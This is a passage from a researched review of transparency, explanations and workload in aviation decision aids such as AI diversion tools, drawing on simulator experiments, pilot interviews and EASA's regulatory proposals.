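The least favorable result comes from Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, in which ten studies of task performance gave no basis for concluding that transparency helps on average in comparable studies. This does not show that transparency makes no difference. Suppose five displays improve performance by 0.8 and five reduce it by 0.2. The average is an improvement of 0.3, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.68, even if each study measured its own display perfectly. The interval includes zero, so an analyst could not conclude that transparency helps on average, although half of the displays worked very well.

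Much of the disagreement probably comes from combining different kinds of transparency and different outcomes. According to Short, Sargent and colleagues count explanations, confidence ratings and raw data as transparency. They also report trust and dependence, which can rise without anyone making better decisions. A display might reduce errors in judging a proposal without improving performance across a whole task, or the reverse. The six experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues pooled agree fairly well because they share a task, so their average is more precise but covers a narrower range of work. For a diversion tool, the experiments on proposals are the best guide available. They give good grounds to expect that crews will accept sound advice faster, but weaker grounds to expect that they will catch more unsound advice.

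### Nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and Jamieson's 2021 experiments are especially useful because they tested licensed nuclear operators who had to run a plant at the same time. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three of the experiments.

In the first experiment, the control room displays showed the automation's current activity beside the pump or valve it was controlling, and operators could call up more detail on separate displays. Operators reported lower workload, responded faster to faults, detected more deviations and completed more of their goals. Their ratings of their own situation awareness did not change. In the second experiment, the automation also gave spoken and written messages. Situation awareness improved when the messages included both what equipment had failed and why, but not when they included only what had failed.

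The third experiment used a more independent system that started up the whole plant. Two extra displays listed its current step, the actions still to come and its history. Operators with these displays reported neither better awareness nor lower workload. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks of their own. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that watching both the plant and the automation was too much, and that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant.

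The third experiment changed both the automation and the position of the information, so we cannot tell which change removed the benefit. The result is still a reason for caution about a tool on a tablet, which shows its reasons on a separate screen away from the flight instruments. A line of explanation beside the route on the navigation display would be closer to the arrangement that worked.

### Which kinds of neglect reasons could reduce

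Showing the reasoning cannot help a captain who has not noticed the message. It could even make the captain more likely to miss the next message while still reading the last explanation.

Showing reasons also does little to stop pilots from putting advice off. The full message in the SAT example is 56 words long, compared with ten for the goal alone, and takes about 14 seconds to read at four words a second, so it is a less attractive task in STOM's terms. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, also found that reasons did not make up for having less time to decide. One part of the message might still help, because the captain can see the consequence of waiting from "20 minutes, below the 30-minute reserve".

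Showing the reasoning is more likely to help when a crew discounts advice because of the system's past errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared a moderate amount of explanation with a fuller one, using systems that were right 65 or 90 percent of the time. With moderate explanation, people accepted correct advice less often when it came from the less reliable system. With the fuller explanation, the system's reliability made no significant difference to how often they accepted correct advice. Apparently, they could judge each recommendation on its merits rather than by the system's record.

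In that experiment, fuller explanation had no overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. Among people who received the fuller explanation, those with the more reliable system rejected less of its wrong advice, so a good record could still make people careless. Short describes two other experiments that varied both reliability and transparency and found that neither changed the effect of the other. In her own two experiments, with 208 and 163 people, participants decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow. There was a trend for the underlying data to help most when the forecasts were less reliable. Together, these results give only modest support for showing the reasoning behind a recommendation.

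Reasons are most directly relevant when a captain reads the advice and declines it. If the captain declined because of a misunderstanding, the explanation can correct it. If the captain simply prefers another method, as the controllers did when they turned down their colleagues' solutions, the reasons can show that the unfamiliar method is sound. And if the captain knows that B is filling up with other flights, the reasons can confirm that the tool didn't account for them, so showing the reasoning would be useful even though the crew still rejected the advice.

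Showing the reasoning does not supply information that both the captain and the tool lack. If neither has information about the traffic at B, a list of reasons favoring B will look complete unless the captain stops to ask what is missing.

### What Europe's regulator proposes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has no final rules yet on how AI should explain its advice to crews. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the aim is to prepare for later requirements on AI-based assistance and on teams of people and AI. On June 3, 2026, EASA released a draft of its broader technical guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, and invited comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). The rulemaking builds on the previous issue,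 from 2024, according to EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

The agency summarized its position in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. It wants users, organizations and authorities to have the information they need to understand an AI system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. A list such as "Checked: fuel, runway, weather" would partly show a diversion tool's limitations, but the paper does not prescribe this format or require a full explanation with every message.

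EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. A tool that recommends an airport and leaves the decision to the crew fits Level 1, assistance to a human user. At Level 2 the system makes some decisions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are unrelated to the three in the SAT model. The agency also suggests questions for authorities to ask developers, including how they have handled explanations, overrides and training, and whether people can realistically do what the developers expect of them when something goes wrong.

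The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a firmer line. Quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach their decisions. This demand is partly about investigating failures afterwards, and a detailed log could meet that need without showing a busy crew any explanation.

EASA also wants the effort spent proving a system safe to match how heavily people rely on it. If good reasons lead crews to check a tool's advice less, as they did for Loft's participants and Sadler's pilots, a tool that explains its advice well may need stronger proof of its accuracy than one that does not.

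## The case for giving reasons before the emergency, not during it

A tool's reasons can help a crew only if a pilot has time to read them. In the bad-weather descent, the captain would have to read the case for airport B while answering the controller and monitoring the first officer's flying. An hour earlier, in cruise, the captain could have studied B's runway, weather and distance without neglecting anything urgent. A short message might then have been enough during the descent.

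Both of Wickens's models imply that long explanations are a disadvantage in busy periods. Reading an explanation competes with other visual tasks, and listening to one competes with the radio. Both take up verbal thought, and the extra length makes the captain more likely to put off the recommendation. So reasons could make advice easier to judge but make a busy captain less likely to get around to judging it.

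### Time to read one sentence

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Brysbaert's figure for reading aloud is 183 words a minute, a rough guide to how long a spoken message would last.

Suppose TCAS gave the instruction "Climb, because the other aircraft is descending through your altitude and will pass within 200 feet in about 25 seconds." The table compares this message with the made-up diversion message from the SAT example.

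| Message | Words | Silent reading | Reading aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crosswind here will exceed limits in 10 minutes" | 8 | 2.0 s | 2.6 s |
| The reason for the TCAS climb | 20 | 5.0 s | 6.6 s |
| The full diversion message, with goal, rationale and projected outcome | 56 | 14.1 s | 18.4 s |

TCAS assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds, and reading the sentence would take all five. A pilot who read it and then took the usual five seconds to respond would lose about 125 feet of separation.

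A diversion usually allows far more time than a collision advisory. If the crosswind will exceed limits in ten minutes, reading a 20-word reason takes less than 1 percent of that time, and reading the full message takes a little over 2 percent. Reading time rules out a written explanation for a collision advisory, but not for most diversions.

When the advice is to divert, checking the reason takes longer than reading it. The captain may need to look up the weather at B or ask the controller about traffic, and a single radio exchange can take longer than reading the sentence. A captain who keeps looking up at the flight instruments will also read more slowly than average and may lose their place each time.

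### Describing the problem or commanding a response

A designer with room for only a few words can use a status display or a command display. A status display describes the problem, which is close to giving a reason, and leaves the crew to work out the response. A command display recommends a response, which saves the crew that step but gives them little or no reason for the recommendation.

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two kinds of display in simulated flights through icing conditions. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, describes the same experiment. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing where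 the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond.

Ice formed on the wings in eight of the approaches, on the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the tail) in another eight, and nowhere in the remaining four. The location matters because ice can make either surface stall (lose lift), and a pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but raises it to recover from a tailplane stall. The aids were right 70 percent of the time.

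Both displays helped when their information was correct. Pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, 18 percent with correct information, and 89 percent with wrong information. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. The stall figures combine the two displays, so they do not show how much safer the status display was.

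If these rates held for every approach, pilots using an aid that was right 70 percent of the time would stall in about 39 percent of cases (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to match the stall rate without one, and perhaps more often, since pilots might check a more accurate aid less.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where a command may be worth the risk of an occasional wrong action. They favor status displays when a wrong action would be very harmful or the pilot has more time.

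By that standard, TCAS should give commands, and a diversion tool should usually describe conditions at nearby airports. But the experiment also shows that a description can mislead. Pilots often cannot see the tailplane, so they had little chance to check where the ice was. An airport's weather and runway length are easier to check if the crew has time.

### Pilots who refused to judge the tool in an emergency

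Trust calibration means matching one's trust in a system to its reliability. Much of the research on explanations expects people to do this for each recommendation, using the reasons to decide whether to accept it. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented this idea to three pilots. The pilots rejected it for emergencies and wanted assurance beforehand that the system was trustworthy.

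Zhang, Storath and colleagues then interviewed eight pilots, who had an average of 10,279 flying hours (*Resilience Through Appropriation*, 2023). Seven flew for German airlines, and the eighth was a former fighter pilot who tested passenger aircraft. Each pilot first recalled a difficult diversion, then discussed two mock-ups of a diversion tool using a scenario in which a passenger was having a heart attack.

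One mock-up ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other showed data on nearby airports throughout the flight, marked possible problems and explained each mark in a sentence or two, but didn't rank the airports. The interviewers then asked the pilots what they would do if the airport that looked best lay in a no-fly zone that the system had no information about.

Seven of the eight said they would use a system only if they could rely on it, and they did not want to wonder during a decision whether it was right. One said that using a system while doubting it "occupies me more than making the decision myself." Yet five mentioned the danger of overreliance, six said they would double-check the system, and five said they would reach their own decision first.

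Zhang and colleagues think that both attitudes make sense if pilots want to use the tool's information in their own decision rather than spend the emergency supervising the tool. The pilots may also have been asking for a guarantee that no designer can give. One pilot doubted that any system could cover everything that matters in a diversion, such as whether an airport's fire service could handle an aircraft landing without its wheels.

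Because diversions are rare, pilots would also have little practice with a tool that appeared only in emergencies. One pilot recalled four or five diversions in 12 years and doubted that colleagues would accept an unfamiliar system during one. A tool that ran on every flight would let pilots learn how it behaves and what its limits are while little was at stake.

The interviews give less support to replacing recommendations altogether. The first three pilots seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints, but in the full group five preferred the ranking mock-up and two preferred the hints. Pilots liked the ranking because it made good options obvious and cluttered the screen less. Five said they would prefer a combination. These opinions were based on mock-ups, since none of the pilots had used either design in flight.

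### Four versions of a diversion tool

Zhang and colleagues use the term "continuous support" for hints about nearby airports that appear during normal flight as well as in an emergency. They tested it in the 2024 simulator experiment with 32 airline pilots. All the pilots had the same table of airport data, but each of the four groups of eight received a different kind of help with it.

| Version | During normal flight | During the emergency |
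|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Airport data only |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Data with colored highlights, ranked airports and up to three recommendations |
| Continuous support | Data with highlights | Data with highlights adjusted to the emergency, but no recommendations |
| Both | Data with highlights | Data with highlights, ranked airports and up to three recommendations |

In normal flight, yellow and red highlights marked conditions that could matter in any diversion, such as a wet runway. In an emergency, the pilot selected its type and the highlights changed to match. For example, a 16-knot crosswind might not need a highlight when the aircraft is working normally, but could be critical after an engine failure.

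The closest test of the value of early reasons is the comparison between the recommendation group and the group that had both kinds of help. Both groups saw recommendations and highlights during the emergency, but only the second had seen highlights beforehand. No group saw reasons beforehand and then a recommendation without reasons during the emergency. The experiment can therefore suggest whether early reasons are worth adding, but not whether designers should remove the later ones.

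Each pilot flew three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva on the way to London. The second was the heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the third was the closure of Hamburg. Four other pilots had discussed the scenarios beforehand so the researchers could learn how crews would approach them.

The researchers designed the engine failure so that pilots would agree with the tool and begin to trust it. The tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. By the time Hamburg closed, the pilots had seen the tool give two reasonable recommendations or sets of hints, which may have made them less suspicious of the third.

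### Who chose Hanover

The closure of Hamburg tested whether pilots would consider the traffic heading for Hanover, a factor the tool left out. The pilots who discussed the scenario beforehand had mentioned that traffic without prompting.

| Version | Chose Hanover | 95 percent confidence interval | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 2–47% | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 41–93% | 2 of 8 |
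| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 22–78% | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 14–69% | 5 of 8 |

The last column better measures whether pilots thought beyond the tool. Seven of the eight pilots without AI chose Berlin, but only five of them mentioned traffic at Hanover. Five pilots in the group with both kinds of help also mentioned it, but only two did in the group with recommendations alone.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the pilots' reasoning. A pilot who reasons forward starts from the situation and works toward an airport. One who reasons backward starts from the recommended airport and looks for anything wrong with it, which makes it easy to miss a problem that the screen does not show. Early hints could encourage forward reasoning because pilots have already formed a view by the time the recommendation arrives.

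The pattern fits that explanation, but the groups are too small to establish it. If early hints had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap at least as wide as six to three in the same direction about 16 percent of the time. For the gap between six with recommendations and four with continuous support, the figure is about 30 percent. The evidence that recommendations increased overreliance compared with no AI is stronger than the evidence that early hints reduced it.

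Hanover was also a plausible choice. Pilots who asked which airports the airline preferred were told Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. The researchers counted a choice of Hanover as overreliance only because the pilot had not considered traffic. Some pilots leaned toward Hanover but planned to ask the controller how busy it was. The researchers told them the airport was running out of space and did not count them as overreliant.

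### How quickly the pilots decided

The researchers timed each decision from when the pilot opened the tool, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot named an airport.

| Scenario | Comparison | Average time saved | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Recommendations, compared with no AI | 85 s | −4 to 174 s |
| Engine failure | Continuous support, compared with no AI | 99 s | 10 to 188 s |
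| Engine failure | Both, compared with no AI | 119 s | 30 to 208 s |
| Heart attack | Both, compared with recommendations alone | 82 s | −6 to 170 s |

The other comparisons showed no clear difference. In the Hamburg scenario, the pilots had no time pressure and compared airports carefully whichever version they had.

Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to decide faster with recommendations than with continuous support, but the pilots did not. Those who saw a recommendation without preparation had to check it first, which seems to have used up the time it saved. In the heart attack scenario, many pilots with both kinds of help had already picked out Casablanca in case they needed to land quickly, and the recommendation then confirmed their plan. An 82-second saving would matter in a medical emergency, but the interval around that estimate includes zero.

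The timing also didn't count how long pilots spent studying the airports before the emergency. Continuous support moved some of the work earlier in the flight, which helps during quiet cruise but would help much less if the crew were already busy with turbulence and radio calls.

The pilots only had to announce where they would go. They did not negotiate with a controller, enter a new route or fly the diversion, and each worked without a second pilot. In the engine failure scenario, they dealt with the engine before the timing began. The experiment therefore measured how long pilots take to choose an airport when choosing is their main task. It did not test whether a captain in the middle of a radio exchange would notice the recommendation or put off considering it.

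A pilot may also decide faster because there is less to consider. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues (2024) showed six airline pilots mock-ups of three assistants for rerouting a flight from Marseille to Munich around bad weather. All three assistants offered further explanation on request.

The pilots decided faster with an assistant that offered a single route for minor threats than with those that offered two or three. Hentati and colleagues suspect that pilots sometimes accepted the single route because they had nothing to compare it with. The pilots preferred a choice of three. The study involved six pilots and no flying, so it is only suggestive, but it shows why decision time is a poor measure of whether early reasons led to a better choice.

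### What can be explained in advance

Many of the 32 pilots' questions were about what the data meant. Seventeen pilots wanted to know what the tool took into account. For example, they asked whether the time to an airport included the approach, and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why the tool had made a particular recommendation, but half of the pilots used a version that made no recommendations.

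Most of these questions have the same answer on every flight. Pilots could learn the answers in training or look them up during cruise, which would leave less to explain in an emergency. A pilot can use a message such as "45 minutes of fuel at B" at a glance only if they already know whether the 45 minutes includes the reserve.

A more general explanation in advance did not prevent the mistake at Hanover. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations overlooked traffic, despite a briefing on what the AI left out. They knew enough to doubt the advice but did not apply that knowledge at the right moment. A short reminder beside the recommendation, such as "traffic not checked," might have helped more than the briefing and would take less than a second to read.

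That reminder would give pilots a reason, during the emergency, not to trust the advice completely. They would not have to evaluate the tool's whole argument, so the reminder might also satisfy the pilots who refused to work out how much to trust the tool while under pressure. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a reminder.

### Early hints can mislead too

Half of the pilots with continuous support alone chose Hanover, although nothing on the screen recommended it. The highlights may have pushed them toward it. Several alternatives, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the tool marked in red. Pilots without AI either mentioned the wet runways briefly as unimportant or did not mention them. Many pilots with highlights also considered them unimportant but found the red hard to ignore.

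A hint can therefore steer a decision without naming an airport. Showing it early may make the problem worse, because a pilot who has seen Berlin marked in red for an hour may no longer consider it an option. The experiment could not test this, because its pilots had only a few minutes with the hints. Designers could reserve red for conditions that would rule out a landing, but they would have to decide in advance which conditions those are.

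Even so, every pilot who discussed hints and highlights accepted them in principle. Opinion on recommendations was split, with seventeen pilots finding them helpful or wanting them added and eleven rejecting them or finding them unhelpful. Pilots may be less wary of being influenced by a colored cell than by an explicit proposal, which is a reason to test hints as strictly as recommendations.

### Preparing for the wrong emergency

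Of the three scenarios, only the heart attack closely matched what the pilots had prepared for. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and the aircraft had moved a good distance by then, so they had to look at the airports again. Most had prepared for an emergency requiring a quick landing, so their plans were of little use when Hamburg closed and they needed an airport convenient for the city.

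Training for one emergency can cause similar trouble in another. In October 1994, an airliner rolled out of control in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, and crashed. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a NASA-sponsored study in which 40 newly hired airline pilots faced a recreation of the upset in a simulator. Fewer than half recovered. They appeared to use the responses they had learned for steep banks and ordinary stalls, but did not take the extra steps this kind of upset required.

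The 2024 experiment probably also made preparation look easier than it is. Each scenario began only a couple of minutes before the emergency, and the pilots knew they were there to make diversion decisions. On an ordinary flight, a pilot would have to keep checking the table for hours and would almost never need it. In Kennedy and colleagues' landing experiment, people who only monitored the automation had attention to spare and still missed a truck on the runway.

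### Hazards without warning

Some hazards leave no time to prepare. In a survey of regional airline pilots reported by Bragg and colleagues, respondents described their worst encounters with ice as sudden, with the aircraft's performance deteriorating rapidly. Only 386 of 6,407 pilots replied, so the survey cannot show how common such encounters are. Still, the pilots' accounts show that a tool may have to alert a crew to a problem before it has had any chance to help them understand it.

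The team's proposed icing display included a trend line showing how conditions were changing, so that pilots could follow a slow buildup of ice. For a sudden buildup, pilots needed an alert that would catch their attention immediately, and giving reasons early cannot replace that alert.

Crews can sometimes prepare for events they can't predict. Nobody can predict a passenger's heart attack, but a crew over the Atlantic can work out in advance which airport is closest and whether its weather is good enough. Continuous support helps the crew prepare these options. It works best when the same options suit many different emergencies, and helps less when the emergency changes what the aircraft can do.

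Zhang and colleagues cite Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 as an example of a poor diversion decision. The flight left Crete for Hanover in July 2000, but the landing gear did not fully retract after takeoff, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

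Hints in normal flight could have shown that both airports were open, but the fuel calculation changed only after the gear failed. So a tool would have had to explain during the emergency why continuing to Vienna was dangerous, and the crew would have had time to read the explanation.

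## What heavy workload does to reliance on advice and the use of explanations

Heavy workload could make pilots follow advice less or more. A busy captain may put off a recommendation that takes time to judge, as STOM predicts, or may save time by accepting it without checking. It is also unclear whether busy people use the reasons a system gives them.

Some experiments on workload gave people more tasks to do at once, while others made the decision itself harder or added an explanation to the screen. The experiments that added tasks are the most relevant to the bad-weather descent, because radio calls give the captain another task to handle.

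### Following more and checking less

In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance and Reliance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) had 30 people supervise simulated drones while doing several tasks at once. An AI system helped with one of the tasks by giving alerts, many of them false, and explanations that contained only basic perceptual information. Every participant worked under all six combinations of workload (low, medium or high) and priority for the AI-assisted task (low or high).

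As workload rose, participants did worse on the AI-assisted task and relied more on the AI's output, especially when the task had low priority. They also checked a smaller share of the alerts, even though many were false. Alami and colleagues consider it reasonable for busy people to hand some of the work to the AI, but checking less left participants more exposed to its mistakes.

Busy participants in Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant also stopped checking very unreliable alarms, but they mostly ignored the alarms. Workload seems to have reduced checking in both experiments without determining whether people then followed the system or ignored it.

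By contrast, the use of explanations varied significantly with task priority but not with workload. People may decide whether to look at an explanation mainly by how much the task matters. However, an experiment with 30 people can easily miss a moderate effect of workload, and these explanations were simpler than a full explanation of why a pilot should divert to another airport.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found a similar tendency to accept help among 17 US Army aviators, who averaged 2,188 flying hours. The aviators used an Army version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for four trials of about five minutes each. They could hand any of the four tasks to automation at any time. If their performance on a task fell below a threshold, a prompt suggested handing it over.

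The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher (an average of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not). This correlation doesn't show that workload led them to accept, because the prompts appeared only when an aviator was already doing badly. Falling behind could have raised the workload rating and also shown the aviator that help was needed. The researchers also varied the order of easy and hard periods, which had no significant effect on the use of automation, but this was a weak test of workload because both orders included both kinds of period.

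Without a prompt, the aviators mostly handed over to automation the tasks that needed constant attention. They handed over fuel management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but the radio in only 25 and the monitoring of lights and gauges in 24. They used automation about equally often whether it was 70 or 90 percent reliable, and their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it.

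Automation improved the aviators' scores but did not lower their workload ratings. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the tasks they had handed over. A busy pilot may therefore accept help in the hope of less work, yet find that the flight feels no easier.

### When the decision itself is hard

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of workload. They asked 34 people, with an average age of 26, to identify objects in 240 images obscured by visual noise. For each image, participants had six seconds to choose one of four answers. They then saw the AI's answer, which was right 80 percent of the time, and chose again. For half the images, they also saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI's answer.

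The researchers estimated workload from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, during the first choice. Slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen with mental effort, while alpha waves further back tend to weaken. The researchers therefore calculated

workload = frontal theta power / parietal alpha power

where "parietal" refers to the upper back part of the head. A program then sorted each person's decisions into high and low workload. For images that the researchers had classed in advance as easy or hard, the result matched their classification 79 percent of the time.

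On low-workload decisions, participants using the AI were more accurate than they or the AI were alone. On high-workload decisions, they were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they relied on it too much. Their odds of keeping a right answer when the AI suggested a wrong one were about a tenth of what they were on low-workload decisions (odds ratio 0.10, 95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). For example, someone who resisted 90 percent of the wrong advice on low-workload decisions would resist a little under half of it on high-workload ones.

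The scoring exaggerates this drop. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI suggested a different wrong answer, switching counted as overreliance, but keeping the first answer was left out of the score. Hard images lead to more wrong first answers, so the score would fall even if people switched equally often. But the odds would then fall only in proportion to the share of first answers that were right. That share would have to fall by a factor of ten to explain the whole drop, so much of it is probably real.

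Participants did not accept correct advice significantly more often on hard decisions. They had become worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, rather than simply deciding to trust the AI. Zhang and colleagues also point out that deciding before seeing the advice usually reduces overreliance, so people who see the advice immediately might do worse.

The heat maps had no significant effect at either workload level. They may have been poorly suited to catching errors, because a heat map can highlight the correct object even when the AI misnames it. A small benefit is still possible. On hard decisions, the odds of a correct final answer were 14 percent higher with heat maps, with a confidence interval from 3 percent lower to 36 percent higher.

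This experiment applies more to a crew choosing between two closely matched airports than to a captain interrupted by the radio. The participants had nothing else to do, but the images did not give them enough information to be sure, whereas the captain may know exactly what to check but not have time to do it.

### Who can use the reasons

Explanations also seem to help some people more than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* compared no, medium and high transparency and found that only people with good attentional control benefited.

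This fits the idea that people need spare mental capacity to use an explanation. But the experiment compared different people, not the same people under light and heavy workload. A pilot with excellent attentional control may have little attention to spare during a busy descent. An experiment that also varied workload could test whether such a pilot would then lose the benefit of explanations.

Training may be a more practical remedy than selecting pilots for their attentional control. Alami's August 2024 University of Virginia dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, reports an observational case study and two controlled experiments. Training helped people use explainable AI appropriately and reduced blind reliance on its recommendations. Real-time training based on the AI's explanations could improve performance and match trust to the system's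 abilities as effectively as traditional guided training.

Some of the benefit of explanations might therefore come during practice, before a pilot has to make an urgent decision. The dissertation also found that high workload and low task priority impaired the proper use of explainable AI. An airline would need to test its training under heavy workload, since pilots who use explanations well in a classroom may stop doing so in a busy cockpit.

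### Whether explanations add to the workload

Reviews cited in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no increase in perceived workload with greater transparency. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion about workload and recommends hiding most information about the automation when pilots are busy.

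Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of 2,590 flying hours, performed the Army task battery. A computer model estimated their workload from the tasks on the screen. When the estimate rose too high, the system suggested automating a task or automated it without the aviator's approval. When the estimate fell too low, the system suggested handing the task back or handed it back automatically. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered these changes, and let the aviators adjust some of the system's decisions. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with and without the panel for each handover method.

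Vogl and colleagues say that the panel increased workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking and at monitoring the lights. In their own averages, however, the aviators did better at both with the panel. The figures below combine the sessions with suggested and automatic handovers.

| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
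| Light-monitoring score (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Workload rated during the task, from 1 to 10 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Workload rated afterwards, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Understanding of the current situation, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Anticipation of what would happen next, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and light monitoring, differed significantly, and both were better with the panel. The pilots' own workload ratings hardly changed. Before combining the measures, the researchers reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload. A misreading of the reversed scores may explain the contradiction.

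The panel had mixed effects on situation awareness. On average, pilots understood the current situation better without the panel but anticipated what would happen next better with it. The report's text, however, states that hiding the panel improved both. The averages do not support a general rule that busy pilots should see less. The panel also explained when the system classified a pilot as overloaded, which is different from explaining why one airport is better than another.

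The results for handovers are more consistent. Pilots scored 0.84 for understanding the situation when they could accept or refuse a handover, compared with 0.64 when the system acted by itself. When they had the choice, they also spent about 13 percent of their looking time on the fuel task while it was automated, compared with 26 percent when the system had taken it over without asking. Taking work away from pilots without their agreement may therefore give them more to monitor.

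Workload can also be lower when advice comes with an explanation. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experienced controllers, most of them now instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. A program proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. The plain version showed the new flight paths and the instructions to give. The other added a heat map that marked in green where an aircraft could safely change course and in red where it would come too close to another.

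An EEG measure of workload was slightly lower with the heat maps (p = 0.034), and the controllers were more willing to use that version (p = 0.048). With only 21 participants, both results could easily change in a larger study. The EEG measure, a ratio of theta to alpha activity, also cannot show whether the controllers understood the solution more easily or thought about it less. The analysis did not cover whether they became better at rejecting poor solutions.

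In interviews, the experienced controllers generally preferred the plain version. They worried that heat maps would clutter the display and hide important information, and said the program left out some factors they consider, such as spreading delays fairly across flights. The students were more open to the heat maps. Participants saw detailed explanations as more useful for training and planning than for live traffic.

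Both groups thought access to explanations on demand would be most useful when the work was heavy or complex, but having that choice did not improve accuracy in the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. Cartocci and colleagues did not vary the controllers' workload, so their experiment cannot show whether busy controllers would ask for an explanation.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) also compares types of explanation, using a simulator in which conditions change as people work. It measures performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Measuring these together is useful because people can prefer an explanation, or feel less busy with it, without making better decisions.

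### Guidance that changes with workload

If the right amount of explanation depends on workload, a system could measure workload and adjust its explanations. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that guides pilots through preflight checks in a virtual-reality cockpit. A sensor under the headset uses near-infrared light to track blood flow at the front of the brain. Software then classifies the pilot's working memory, perception and attention as underloaded, overloaded or in a comfortable range, and a language model uses 28 rules to choose the guidance.

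| Pilot's state | Form of guidance | Amount of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Underloaded | Visual cues with text, and sometimes sound | More detail |
| Comfortable | Visual cues and sound | Commands with some context |
| Overloaded | Mainly visual cues, such as a ghostly hand pointing to the next control | Essential commands only |

The adaptive system sends guidance when a pilot makes an error or does nothing for 20 seconds. Wen and colleagues tested it with eight licensed pilots, comparing it with a baseline and with randomly chosen guidance. Pilots using the adaptive system spent more time in the comfortable range for working memory and perception, and finished their tasks faster.

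Preflight checks are much easier to support than a diversion because the correct next step is usually known and the pilot is not also flying. The experiment therefore shows that a system can adjust its guidance to a pilot's measured state, but not that doing so helps pilots judge uncertain advice.

The rule for overload may also suit a captain on the radio better than a pilot flying by hand, for whom speech should work better, according to the multiple resource model. An adaptive system would have to account for what the pilot was doing as well as how busy they were.

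Measuring overload is also difficult. Wen and colleagues describe earlier research in which activity at the front of the brain rose with workload but fell again once people were overloaded. An overloaded pilot could therefore produce the same reading as a comfortable one, and a system that relied on that reading might add detail when the pilot was least able to use it. Vogl and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating workload from the tasks on the screen. Their model could also forecast workload five seconds ahead, but only because the researchers had scripted every task, which can't be done for events on a real flight such as radio calls.

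### Advice that removes work and advice that adds it

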